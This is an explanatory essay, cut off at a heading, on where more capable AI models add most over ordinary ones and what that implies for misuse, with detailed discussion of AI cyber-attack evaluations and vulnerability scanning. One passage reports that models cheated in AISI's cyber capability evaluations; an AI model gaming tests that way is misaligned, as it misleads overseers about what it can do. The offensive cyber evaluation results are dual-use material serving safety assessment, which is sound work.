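# Where Marginal AI Capability Gains Matter Most, and What That Means for Misuse

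## What is a marginal capability gain, and how is it measured?

A marginal capability gain is what a somewhat more capable AI model adds over the next best one available. On some tasks it adds almost nothing. For example, nearly any current model can read the vendor, date and total off a scanned receipt, and once those three fields are right, a better model can't improve on them. Doubleword's *Structured Data Extraction* reports a test of five models on 626 receipts in which Qwen3-VL-30B, a small model that anyone can download, beat OpenAI's then flagship GPT-5.2 at a twelfth of the cost. Doubleword is a vendor and so has an interest in the result, but the result is about what one would expect from the task.

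Models differ more in their ability to write an exploit, which is a working means of abusing a flaw in a piece of software. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a benchmark that gives a model a known flaw and asks for the exploit. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how K3 compared with other models, and AISI judged that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber work. The essay *Commoditizing Intelligence* argues that models differ more here because there is no limit to how good they can get at breaking into an application or securing it, whereas there is a limit to how well they can extract data from a receipt.

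This matters for misuse because several of the tasks without an obvious ceiling are also dangerous. If the best model is worth far more than an ordinary one for those tasks, a few models might account for much of the risk, and whoever controls access to them would also control much of that risk. Testing this idea requires a way to measure the gap between two models, and a table of benchmark scores is a poor measure of it.

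### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. An ordinary model is a cheap or freely downloadable one that anyone can use at that date. Many ordinary models are open-weight, which means the developer has published the trained parameters and can no longer control what people do with them. The gap between frontier and ordinary models changes over time. In mid-2026 AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed on cyber tasks about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. A marginal gain therefore depends on the date and on which models the user can access. Someone whom a developer has shut out of its best model may have a much worse next-best option than a large bank has.

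A dual-use capability can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The standard example is finding software flaws, because the person who finds a flaw can repair it or exploit it. Misuse means a person deliberately using a model to cause harm, which excludes accidents and models that misbehave on their own.

Uplift is how much a model increases a person's chance of completing a task, compared with their next best means. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. Uplift and marginal capability gain can differ a lot. A frontier model might give a novice large uplift over a textbook but add nothing over last year's free model, so withholding the frontier model would protect nobody. A model might also beat every other model by a wide margin on some test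 and still give little uplift to a specialist who could already do the work.

### Score against spending

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking the answers. Results are usually reported as one score per model, but that score depends on how long the model had to work. Language models read and write in tokens, chunks of text somewhat shorter than a word on average, and each one costs money. A model limited to sixteen thousand tokens can do little more than think briefly and answer, while one given ten million can write a program, run it, read the error message and start again many times. A curve of score against tokens or money spent therefore describes a model's ability more accurately than a single number.

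These charts almost always have a logarithmic horizontal axis, so each step to the right multiplies the spending instead of adding to it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that this makes results look better than they are, because a straight rising line means that each equal improvement in score costs several times as much as the last.

There are three ways to compare two such curves. The first is to fix the spending and compare the scores. Most published rankings do this, and it works if both curves flatten out early. If they don't, the gap depends on where the tester happened to stop. The second is to fix the score and compare the spending each model needs to reach it. This suits a buyer with a set standard to meet, but it fails when the weaker model can't reach that standard at any level of spending. The third is to compare slopes, meaning how much each model's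 score rises with extra spending.

For example, suppose an older model gains three percentage points each time its budget doubles, and a newer model scores fifteen points higher at the same budget. The older model's owner can close the gap with five doublings, or 32 times the money. That could be a small or large sum, depending on the task. The calculation assumes that the older model's curve keeps rising for all five doublings, and whether it does is one of the main things the tests below are meant to establish.

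### Expected cost per success

When a task either succeeds or fails, cost and ability combine into one figure. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it as follows:

expected cost per success = cost of one attempt ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds

A model that succeeds one time in ten needs ten attempts on average. If the chance of success is zero, the cost is infinite, as it should be for a task the model cannot do.

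Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | Ordinary model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $0.10 | $2.00 |
| Easy task: chance of success | 95% | 99% |
| Easy task: expected cost per success | $0.11 | $2.02 |
| Hard task: chance of success | 0.1% | 25% |
| Hard task: expected cost per success | $100 | $8 |

The frontier model scores higher on the easy task, but each success costs nearly twenty times as much as with the cheaper model. On the hard task, the frontier model succeeds so much more often that each success costs less than a twelfth as much, even though each attempt costs twenty times as much.

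Erol and colleagues also include a human expert among the options, and measure a new model's value by how much it lowers the minimum cost of completing a task by any means. Suppose an expert would do the hard task for $60. The expert was the cheapest option before the frontier model existed, so the new model saves $52 per success. It saves nothing on the easy task, because the ordinary model is still cheaper. This is probably the cleanest formal definition of what a marginal capability gain is worth, and it shows that the value depends on the model, the task and the available alternatives.

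The cost of checking results can widen the gap between models. If a person has to inspect each attempt at $5 each, the hard task costs $5,100 per success with the ordinary model and $28 with the frontier model, so the frontier model's advantage grows from twelvefold to roughly 180-fold. Cheap models can make up for a low success rate through repeated attempts when a computer can check the results for free, as when a program either runs or crashes, but not when checking is expensive.

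The formula also holds only if attempts are independent, like throws of a die. An average success rate of 10 per cent over a hundred tasks could mean that the model has a one-in-ten chance on every task, or that it always solves ten of them and never solves the other ninety. Retrying would help a lot in the first case but not at all in the second.

### What larger budgets reveal

For some years, small token budgets were enough for testing, because models got stuck early and extra tokens didn't help. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security firm Irregular, dates the change to about November 2025. The two organisations reran part of their private cyber tests with much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and up to 1,000 turns at Irregular. Success rates kept rising as the budgets grew, and rose more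 for newer models. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, which again gives a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

The attempts were cheap. An average attempt at AISI's limit cost around $10 and none reached $60, while the cost of Irregular's hardest challenges approached $100. Irregular also found that cost per success first falls and then rises as the budget grows, because very short attempts rarely succeed and very long ones often continue after a mistake that has already ruined them. AISI cautioned that the samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to establish the true success rates.

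*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a broader study by AISI researchers, followed in June. It tested six models (Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks outside security. Every model used the same simple scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. Each model made ten attempts at every task, five with feedback after each answer on whether it was right and five without. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the top of the range that testers normally use.

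| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
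| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains vary between models by almost as much as their own size, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems. Budgets matter in software too, but the gains there are small because testers already allow many tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same line of work, reports an improvement of about 25 per cent on the two software benchmarks when the starting point is one million tokens. HealthBench is the exception, since all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps where a model can check its own work, by running code or testing an exploit, and does little where feedback is weak or absent.

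McFadyen and colleagues added earlier AISI data on two security tests, bringing the total to twelve models released between April 2025 and April 2026. One test is a set of 71 "capture the flag" tasks, self-contained puzzles in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string. All ten models tested on it were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit.

### New tasks, more than cheaper ones

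A newer model can score higher in several ways, with very different consequences. McFadyen and colleagues distinguished three of these. *Reach* is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate attempts, so one lucky run doesn't count. *Reliability* is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach. *Efficiency* is how few tokens it uses on a task it can solve.

Reach improved with each generation on all six benchmarks in this analysis (the five above and the capture-the-flag set), with the largest gains on FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag set. On those two and on TerminalBench, the gains were concentrated in the harder tasks. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved less consistently. Newer models used fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The overall pattern held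 when the comparison was limited to tasks that every model could solve, which controls for newer models using more tokens because they take on harder problems.

In terms of the formula, efficiency lowers the cost of an attempt, reliability raises the chance of success, and reach turns an infinite cost into a finite one. If progress were mostly in efficiency, anyone with an ordinary model could match the frontier by spending more. More spending doesn't close a gap in reach, or at least didn't within the budgets and the scaffold that AISI used. A task out of reach at 50 million tokens might be solvable with 500 million, or with better software around the same model.

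The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, illustrates the difference between getting further through an attack and completing it. A human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it, and no model finished it on less than 30 million tokens. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed the attack in three of ten attempts, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The six-step gap between these averages may understate the difference for an attacker who needs the data at the end of the chain, because completing only 16 steps may be worth nothing to them.

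A starker case came in December, on Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI had built with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes took five hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Breaking into a real company could cost more, because AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The difference between the models is still striking, but a short series of failures like GPT-5.6 Sol's can't establish that a task is out of reach. A model with a true success rate of 26 per cent would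 fail ten times in a row about once in twenty such series.

According to AISI's summary, newer models did worse than their predecessors on between a tenth and a third of tasks, depending on the test.

### How tests distort the gap

The measured gap between two models can be too large or too small, and a test that is too easy may not show a gap at all. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May 2026 Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in the institute's narrow cyber suite every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. With the limit lifted, those tasks could not show any difference between the models. On The Last Ones, a harder test, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Ten runs each are too few to say how large the difference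 is.

AISI kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task on the narrow suite partly for this reason. Without it, success rates were so high that the institute could no longer calculate a time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) that a model completes with a given reliability. The limit makes old and new models comparable but understates what the new ones can do. In AISI's later analysis, the best models had a time horizon at 80 per cent reliability of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

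Part of that jump is unsurprising because longer tasks need more tokens anyway. AISI found that the tokens a model needs grow roughly in line with the time a person would take, or a little more slowly. The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that this isn't a sign of diminishing returns, since people also charge more for longer jobs. It says a better model does the same work somewhat more cheaply, and its costs stay proportionate up to longer tasks before extra spending stops helping. A small budget cuts off the long tasks on which a better model would have pulled ahead, so it tends to shrink the measured gap.

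The scaffold's effect is less predictable. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple design throughout and regard their results as a lower bound, since tailored software can get much more from the same model. Two of their findings suggest that a simple test can exaggerate the newest models' lead. When they split a fixed budget into ten short attempts instead of one long one, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42 to 61 per cent, and older models tended to benefit more than newer ones on all five benchmarks. Repeated answers within one attempt also helped older models more on two of the five. So a comparison that allows each model one try may show an advantage for the newer model that someone using an older one could erase by retrying, provided there is a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

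Scores can also be too high. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut has shown some ingenuity, but not necessarily the skill the test was meant to measure.

### From score to use, and from use to harm

Even a perfect measurement of the gap in scores would not give the gap in usefulness, because points on a benchmark aren't equal in value. Going from 40 to 45 per cent on a task changes little if a person still has to check every answer. Going from 95 to nearly 100 may let the person stop checking. A benchmark also averages over tasks that a given user may not care about, so a model that leads by two points overall may be the only one that can do the task they do care about.

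The step from usefulness to harm is longer. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a person's distance from causing harm as a ladder. Some rungs are already in place because the person has skills, money or equipment. AI can add others, and some remain missing. A better model may therefore make no difference to a well-staffed state agency that already had every rung, or to a lone novice who gains three rungs but still lacks a fourth, such as a laboratory or a way past a guard. The marginal gain enables harm by people in between, for whom the new model supplies the last missing rung and the previous model did not.

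Security tests, for instance, omit several features of real attacks. AISI's earlier cyber ranges begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, and no defenders respond. AISI says its results don't show how these abilities carry over to defended real-world systems.

To find out how much a model helps people, researchers have to run studies with human participants. Vaccaro and colleagues argue for making such studies central to AI safety. The usual design is a randomised trial in which some participants get the model and others don't, but this does not necessarily measure a marginal capability gain. If half the participants get a frontier model and the other half get a search engine, the trial measures uplift over a search engine. Measuring what the frontier model adds when everyone already has an ordinary model would require a third group that uses the ordinary model.

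## Which kinds of task reward the best model far more than an ordinary one?

Two models with nearly equal benchmark scores can produce very unequal results on some tasks. A small advantage makes no difference on a task that both models already do correctly, but it can determine who wins a contest, or whether a long task succeeds when a single mistake would ruin it. Simple arithmetic shows how large these effects can get, although every calculation rests on assumptions that some real tasks violate.

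### Ceilings

*Commoditizing Intelligence* divides office work by whether performance has a cap. Filing a health insurance claim, reconciling accounts and extracting terms from a contract have "defined success", while negotiation, litigation strategy and trading have "no skill cap". It predicts that people will use a frontier model to work out how to do the capped tasks, then switch to something cheaper.

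An AI model applied this split to thirteen fields, with a hybrid class in between, so the results are plausible guesses, not evidence. They are still useful because tasks within the same occupation fall into different classes. In insurance, for example, claims intake has defined success, policy interpretation is a hybrid, and hunting for fraud has no cap.

Some tasks on the capped list are hard to classify, because whether they are capped depends on how one defines the goal and whether anybody is working against it. In résumé parsing, applicants have every reason to write résumés that a parser will rate highly, so the employer needs a parser that is harder to fool. Reading receipts is capped unless employees forge them. Writing unit tests, the small programs that check other programs, is capped if the goal is a test that runs, but not if the goal is to find the fault that everyone else missed.

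Even on a task with a real ceiling, a better model can be worth buying, because errors cost money. Suppose an ordinary model gets one claim in 100 wrong and a frontier model one in 1,000, but the frontier model costs $1.90 more per claim. If an error costs $50 to fix, the better model saves 45 cents per claim, which doesn't cover the extra $1.90. If an error costs $1,000, it saves $9 per claim and is worth buying. The break-even point is an error cost of about $210. METR, a research group that tests AI models, suggests counting "nines" of reliability in such cases, so that 99 per cent is two nines and 99.9 per cent is three. Unlike a percentage score, the number of nines has no maximum.

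### Contests

Many of the uncapped tasks involve an opponent, and then the difference between the two sides matters more than the level of either. Chess players measure that difference with Elo ratings, which predict a player's average result against a given opponent:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

In the Elo rating system, a player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 64 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. A 400-point lead raises that to about 91 per cent. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes the same relationship as a lottery in which each player holds tickets and one ticket picked at random decides the winner. A player who leads by 100 points has 1.78 tickets for each of the opponent's, and one who leads by 400 has ten.

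Suppose two evenly matched companies are fighting a lawsuit over $1 million, so each can expect $500,000. If one switches to a model that gives it a 100-point Elo advantage, its expected winnings rise to $640,000 and the other's fall to $360,000. The other company would then pay up to $140,000 for the same model, which would put both back where they started, minus the cost of the models. A better model can therefore be worth a lot to each side even though it adds nothing to their combined winnings. *Commoditizing Intelligence* argues that the reason to use the best model in a contest is that opponents will use it too.

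A winner-takes-all prize magnifies a small lead, and the less luck matters, the more it does so. Suppose two firms bid for a government contract, and one firm's bids score on average one point higher out of a hundred. If the government split the money in proportion to the scores, the firms would earn almost the same. If the highest score takes everything and luck typically shifts the difference between the scores by ten points, the better firm wins 54 per cent of the time (assuming luck follows a bell curve). If luck typically shifts it by only one point, the better firm wins 84 per cent of the time, and with no luck it always wins. Repetition reduces the role of luck, so a player with a 64 per cent chance of winning each game wins a best-of-seven series 78 per cent of the time.

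A better model gives no further advantage once the opponent is far enough behind. As Fogelson and colleagues point out, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger chess program helps only against other programs. A contest against an opponent who never improves therefore has a ceiling, and other contests may also have one if perfect play is possible.

### Long chains of steps

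Even without an opponent, a task with many sequential steps can magnify small differences between models. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the work, it completes n steps with probability p^n.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Number of steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
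| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025): the number of steps is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p). Raising p from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one point to a benchmark score but makes the longest feasible job ten times as long.

Sinha and colleagues tested this on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common words, each with a number attached, and asked it to keep a running total as words came in. Nearly all the models in one experiment got the first word right almost every time, yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. The team also measured how many words a model could add up in one go with at least 80 per cent accuracy. The figure was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each step had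 the same independent chance of error, this would correspond to an accuracy per step of about 99.99 per cent for GPT-5 and 99.95 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. These models are well behind today's, but the same arithmetic would apply to newer ones.

The table assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step, and impossible to repair. Real models can do better or worse than these assumptions imply. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns and found that the model then made more mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but the tested models that reason at length before answering did not. A model with this weakness does even worse on long tasks than the formula predicts.

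Other evidence suggests that AI agents do better on long tasks than predicted. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) found that a constant failure rate for each minute a human would need fitted METR's data on research-engineering tasks fairly well. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed the data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task, and found that the rate fell as the task went on for every model. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

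If a model completes tasks of a given length half the time, a constant failure rate gives it a 6 per cent chance of success on tasks four times as long, whereas the typical shape of Hamilton's curves gives about 20 per cent. On tasks a quarter of the original length, the chances are 84 per cent with the constant rate and 74 per cent with Hamilton's shape. The shape barely changed from one generation of models to the next, and progress came from a lower failure rate throughout. The data are a poor guide to very high reliability. Two curves that fit about equally well differ by a factor of 20 on the length of task a model can complete 99 per cent of the time, and Ord regards those figures as deeply uncertain.

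Error recovery can shrink or widen the gap between the best model and an ordinary one. Suppose two models have 90 and 99 per cent reliability per step. Without error recovery, their chances of completing 20 steps are 12 and 82 per cent, so the better model is nearly seven times as likely to succeed. If both notice and repair four out of five of their errors, their reliability per step rises to 98 and 99.8 per cent. Their chances of completing the task rise to 67 and 96 per cent, and the better model is less than one and a half times as likely to succeed. But if only the better model can repair its errors, the chances are 12 and 96 per cent, and it is about eight times as likely to succeed.

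A good scaffold can also correct a weak model's errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi without a mistake. The puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, takes just over a million moves at that size. Their software asked the model for one move at a time, discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and collected votes until one answer led by three.

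If p is the chance that one vote is right, and the correct answer competes with a single wrong one, then requiring a lead of k votes gives:

chance that the chosen step is right = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

If a model with 90 per cent reliability per step is run repeatedly until one answer leads by three votes, the chosen answer is right 99.86 per cent of the time. Over 20 steps, its chance of success is 97 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for a model with 99 per cent reliability that runs each step once. Voting takes about four runs per step, so it is also cheaper if the better model costs more than four times as much per run.

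However, this works only if the correct answer is more likely than any wrong one, different votes don't share the same errors, and the software can tell when two answers agree. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy for the puzzle, so the model only had to carry it out. Sinha and colleagues got only marginal gains from majority voting on running totals when a model had to do many additions before answering, which suggests that the voting has to happen at each small step. A long task therefore doesn't favour the frontier model because of its length alone, but it does if nobody can break the work into small steps with recognisable answers, or if working out the steps is the hard part.

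### Searching for rare successes

Some tasks, such as finding a proof or writing a program that passes its tests, need only one success out of many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose a frontier model succeeds 30 per cent of the time and costs $2 per attempt, while an ordinary model costs 10 cents per attempt.

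| Ordinary model's chance per attempt | Attempts needed to match one frontier attempt | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12 | $1.20 |
| 0.01% | about 3,570 | about $357 |
| 0 | no number is enough | – |

An ordinary model that succeeds 3 per cent of the time is a better buy than the best model, but one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts is a very bad buy, even though both might score zero on a short test.

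*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports real examples of both cases. On a set of real software faults, five attempts each with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.6 per cent for about $11. One attempt each with GPT-4o solved 24 per cent for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 per cent for $51. With 250 attempts, the DeepSeek model solved 56 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for the best single-attempt result from any system at the time. This comparison somewhat favours the cheaper model, because people using an expensive model can retry too.

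The eight small models in the Pythia family all failed every problem in a competitive programming set, even with 10,000 attempts at each. But on mathematics problems, one of them went from solving 0.27 per cent with a single attempt to 57 per cent with 10,000. It may therefore take thousands of attempts to tell whether a model rarely solves a problem or cannot solve it at all.

The searcher also has to recognise a success. Brown and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, another small model, answer mathematics problems whose answers a computer couldn't check. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. But the standard ways of picking one answer, such as majority voting, captured almost none of that gain, improving at best from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

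The gain that McFadyen and colleagues got from splitting a budget into short attempts also depended on the kind of task. It was largest on question-and-answer tests and smallest on tasks where the model works in a computing environment that keeps its earlier changes, probably because a fresh attempt at those tasks has to start from nothing.

All of this assumes that failed attempts do no harm. In that case, a model with a 30 per cent chance of success per attempt and one with a 3 per cent chance would both eventually succeed, if their owners could pay for enough attempts. But suppose each failure has a one-in-ten chance of preventing any further attempts, as when a negotiator offends the other side and they walk out. The first model would then eventually succeed 81 per cent of the time and the second only 24 per cent, however much their owners spent.

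### Bottlenecks outside thinking

Better thinking helps little if something else is holding up the work. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei borrows an idea from economics to explain why. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so more pilots don't help if it has run out of planes. He proposes that we consider the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

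Amodei lists five things that can limit those returns. The outside world is slow; cells, for example, grow no faster for a cleverer experimenter. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few measurements to choose between their many ideas. Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better model could predict them only slightly further ahead. People impose constraints through laws, clinical trials and habits. The laws of physics set absolute limits.

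When experiments are the bottleneck, a better model can save more time by needing fewer of them than by thinking faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 20 spent thinking and 80 spent on four equally long experiments run one after another. A model that thinks ten times as fast cuts the total to 82 days, and one that thinks instantly cuts it to 80. But if the model that thinks ten times as fast also chooses its experiments so well that two are enough, the project takes 42 days. Amodei expects more savings of this kind over time, as smarter researchers find ways around limits that were fixed in the short run.

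Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence are already high for the discoveries that matter most in biology. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He reasons that a few people make a large share of these discoveries, that many could have come years earlier, and that they often come from small, poorly funded projects. These reasons are reasonable but not strong. The same people may succeed repeatedly because of better laboratories and colleagues, and it is easy to see in hindsight that a discovery was possible earlier. Amodei also runs Anthropic, which sells frontier models. Still, his general point implies that a better model may help a great deal in choosing what to try but not in obtaining a material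 that nobody will supply.

### Do weaker models catch up?

Even where a better model is worth more today, its lead may not last. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models built on small budgets will approach the best ones. They compare a developer whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year with one who always spends $1,000. Both benefit from better hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold), so the fixed $1,000 buys nearly four times as much effective computing each year. The measure is loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next token of text:

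loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is effective computing. As C grows, the loss falls towards 1.7 but never below it, so each further improvement is smaller. The gap between the two developers first grows and then shrinks towards zero. With these figures, the gap peaks a little over three years after $1,000 was enough for a state-of-the-art model. With an older estimate of the exponent, it peaks after about ten years.

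The evidence was mixed on whether cheap models quickly catch up with the best one, as the theory predicts. On a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the gap between the best model and the best cheap one had closed quickly. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared models by size instead, the gap looked constant or even growing.

They also name some exceptions. The leader stays ahead for longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row. In adversarial settings, a tiny difference in loss may go with a large difference in results, because opponents look for situations that the other side handles badly. Finally, the theory describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, can teach it things that aren't in that text. This last exception is a large one because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement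 learning.

A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues (Fogelson et al.) showed that whether the two models converge depends on the measure. On any measure with an upper limit, their scores eventually converge because both end up close to the limit. On a measure without one, scores converge only if they grow extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing. The number of nines of reliability and the length of task a model can complete both grow much faster than that.

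Both can be true of the same pair of models. Suppose the frontier model always makes a quarter as many errors per step as the ordinary one, while both models improve tenfold.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per step, ordinary model | 8% | 0.8% |
| Errors per step, frontier model | 2% | 0.2% |
| Gap in accuracy per step | 6 points | 0.6 points |
| Steps completed half the time, ordinary model | 8 | 86 |
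| Steps completed half the time, frontier model | 34 | 346 |
| Gap in steps | 26 | 260 |

Someone who checks the model's work after every step would soon stop noticing the difference between the frontier model and an ordinary one, but someone who wants to hand over a whole project would see the gap widen. So the two papers don't really contradict each other, though it is still disputed which measure tracks the value of a given task.

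How much a better model helps with misuse probably depends on the kind of harm. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some harms need only a fixed level of ability, such as enough to guide a novice through a dangerous procedure. Ordinary models would eventually reach that level, and a better model would add little beyond it. There may be no limit, however, to how many targets an attacker can handle or how well the attacker can adapt to an active defender.

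The theory is about the long run and gives little guidance on the next few years, when the gap can widen even if it must eventually close. A lead in reliability is also hard to build through computing alone, because halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute on the usual scaling estimates. The theory also depends on better algorithms reaching everyone, which may take some time if the leading developers keep them secret.

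### What to look for in a domain

Most real tasks combine several of these features, and some can increase the advantage of a better model while others reduce it. For example, designing a drug has no obvious ceiling and rewards a good choice of experiments, but it also requires years of trials, whichever model is used. The table lists what to check.

| Feature | A frontier model may be worth far more if | An ordinary model will probably do if |
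|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Better work keeps bringing better results, or errors are very expensive | Correct is as good as it gets, and errors are cheap to fix |
| Opponent | The opponent is close in ability and still improving | There is no opponent, or the ordinary model already beats them |
| Prize | The winner takes most of it and luck plays a small part | Rewards are roughly in proportion to quality |
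| Length | Many steps depend on each other and one error ruins the work | There are few steps, or errors are easy to notice and undo |
| Structure | Working out the plan is the hard part | Someone can supply the plan and check each small step |
| Chance per attempt | The ordinary model's chance is close to zero | The ordinary model succeeds now and then |
| Checking | A person has to inspect every result | A computer can recognise a success at almost no cost |
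| Cost of failure | A failed attempt does damage or ends the search | Failed attempts cost only computing |
| Bottlenecks | Good judgement is the scarce input, or can reduce the need for others | Experiments, materials or permissions hold up the work regardless |

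## Does computer security reward the most capable model?

The best model leads by much more in some parts of attacking and defending software than in others. Attackers and defenders both have to choose which parts of a program to examine, spot a flaw and work out whether it is real. A defender then repairs the flaw, while an attacker builds an exploit and uses it as one step of a larger attack. Small, cheap models do surprisingly well at the early stages when they run inside good supporting software. Frontier models have led by a wide margin in building exploits and carrying out whole attacks.

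Much of the evidence comes from a dispute that began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could secure important software before similar models became common. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious zero-days, flaws that a program's maintainers don't yet know about. AISLE, a start-up that uses AI to find and repair such flaws, answered that small models could find many of the same ones. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Anthropic sells frontier models and AISLE's system can run on almost any model.

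### Choosing where to look

Large programs are too long to examine with equal care throughout. The kernel, or core, of the FreeBSD operating system has roughly 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic had the model first rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies then examined one file each, starting with the highest ratings. A thousand runs on another operating system, OpenBSD, cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

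AISLE tried the opposite approach with nano-analyzer, which its founder, Stanislav Fort, describes in *System Over Model*. The tool has a cheap model read every file, so nobody has to choose which ones to check. The model writes a short briefing on each file, looks for flaws, and then reviews each suspected flaw several times. It can search the rest of the code during these reviews, but it can't run anything. Scanning the FreeBSD kernel took ten hours with GPT-5.4-nano, the cheapest model OpenAI sold. Together, that scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the tests on other models cost less than $100 in API fees.

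The scan produced hundreds of suspected flaws. AISLE used coding assistants to help review the 30 to 40 that ranked highest, and reported several to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed one of them, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old whose severity was still unclear. The $100 doesn't cover this review, which may have needed more skill than the scan.

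Reading everything cheaply can therefore replace good judgement about where to look, at least for flaws visible within a single file. But the simple tool reliably found only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE's full system had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Some were missed by every model Fort tried.

### Spotting a flaw

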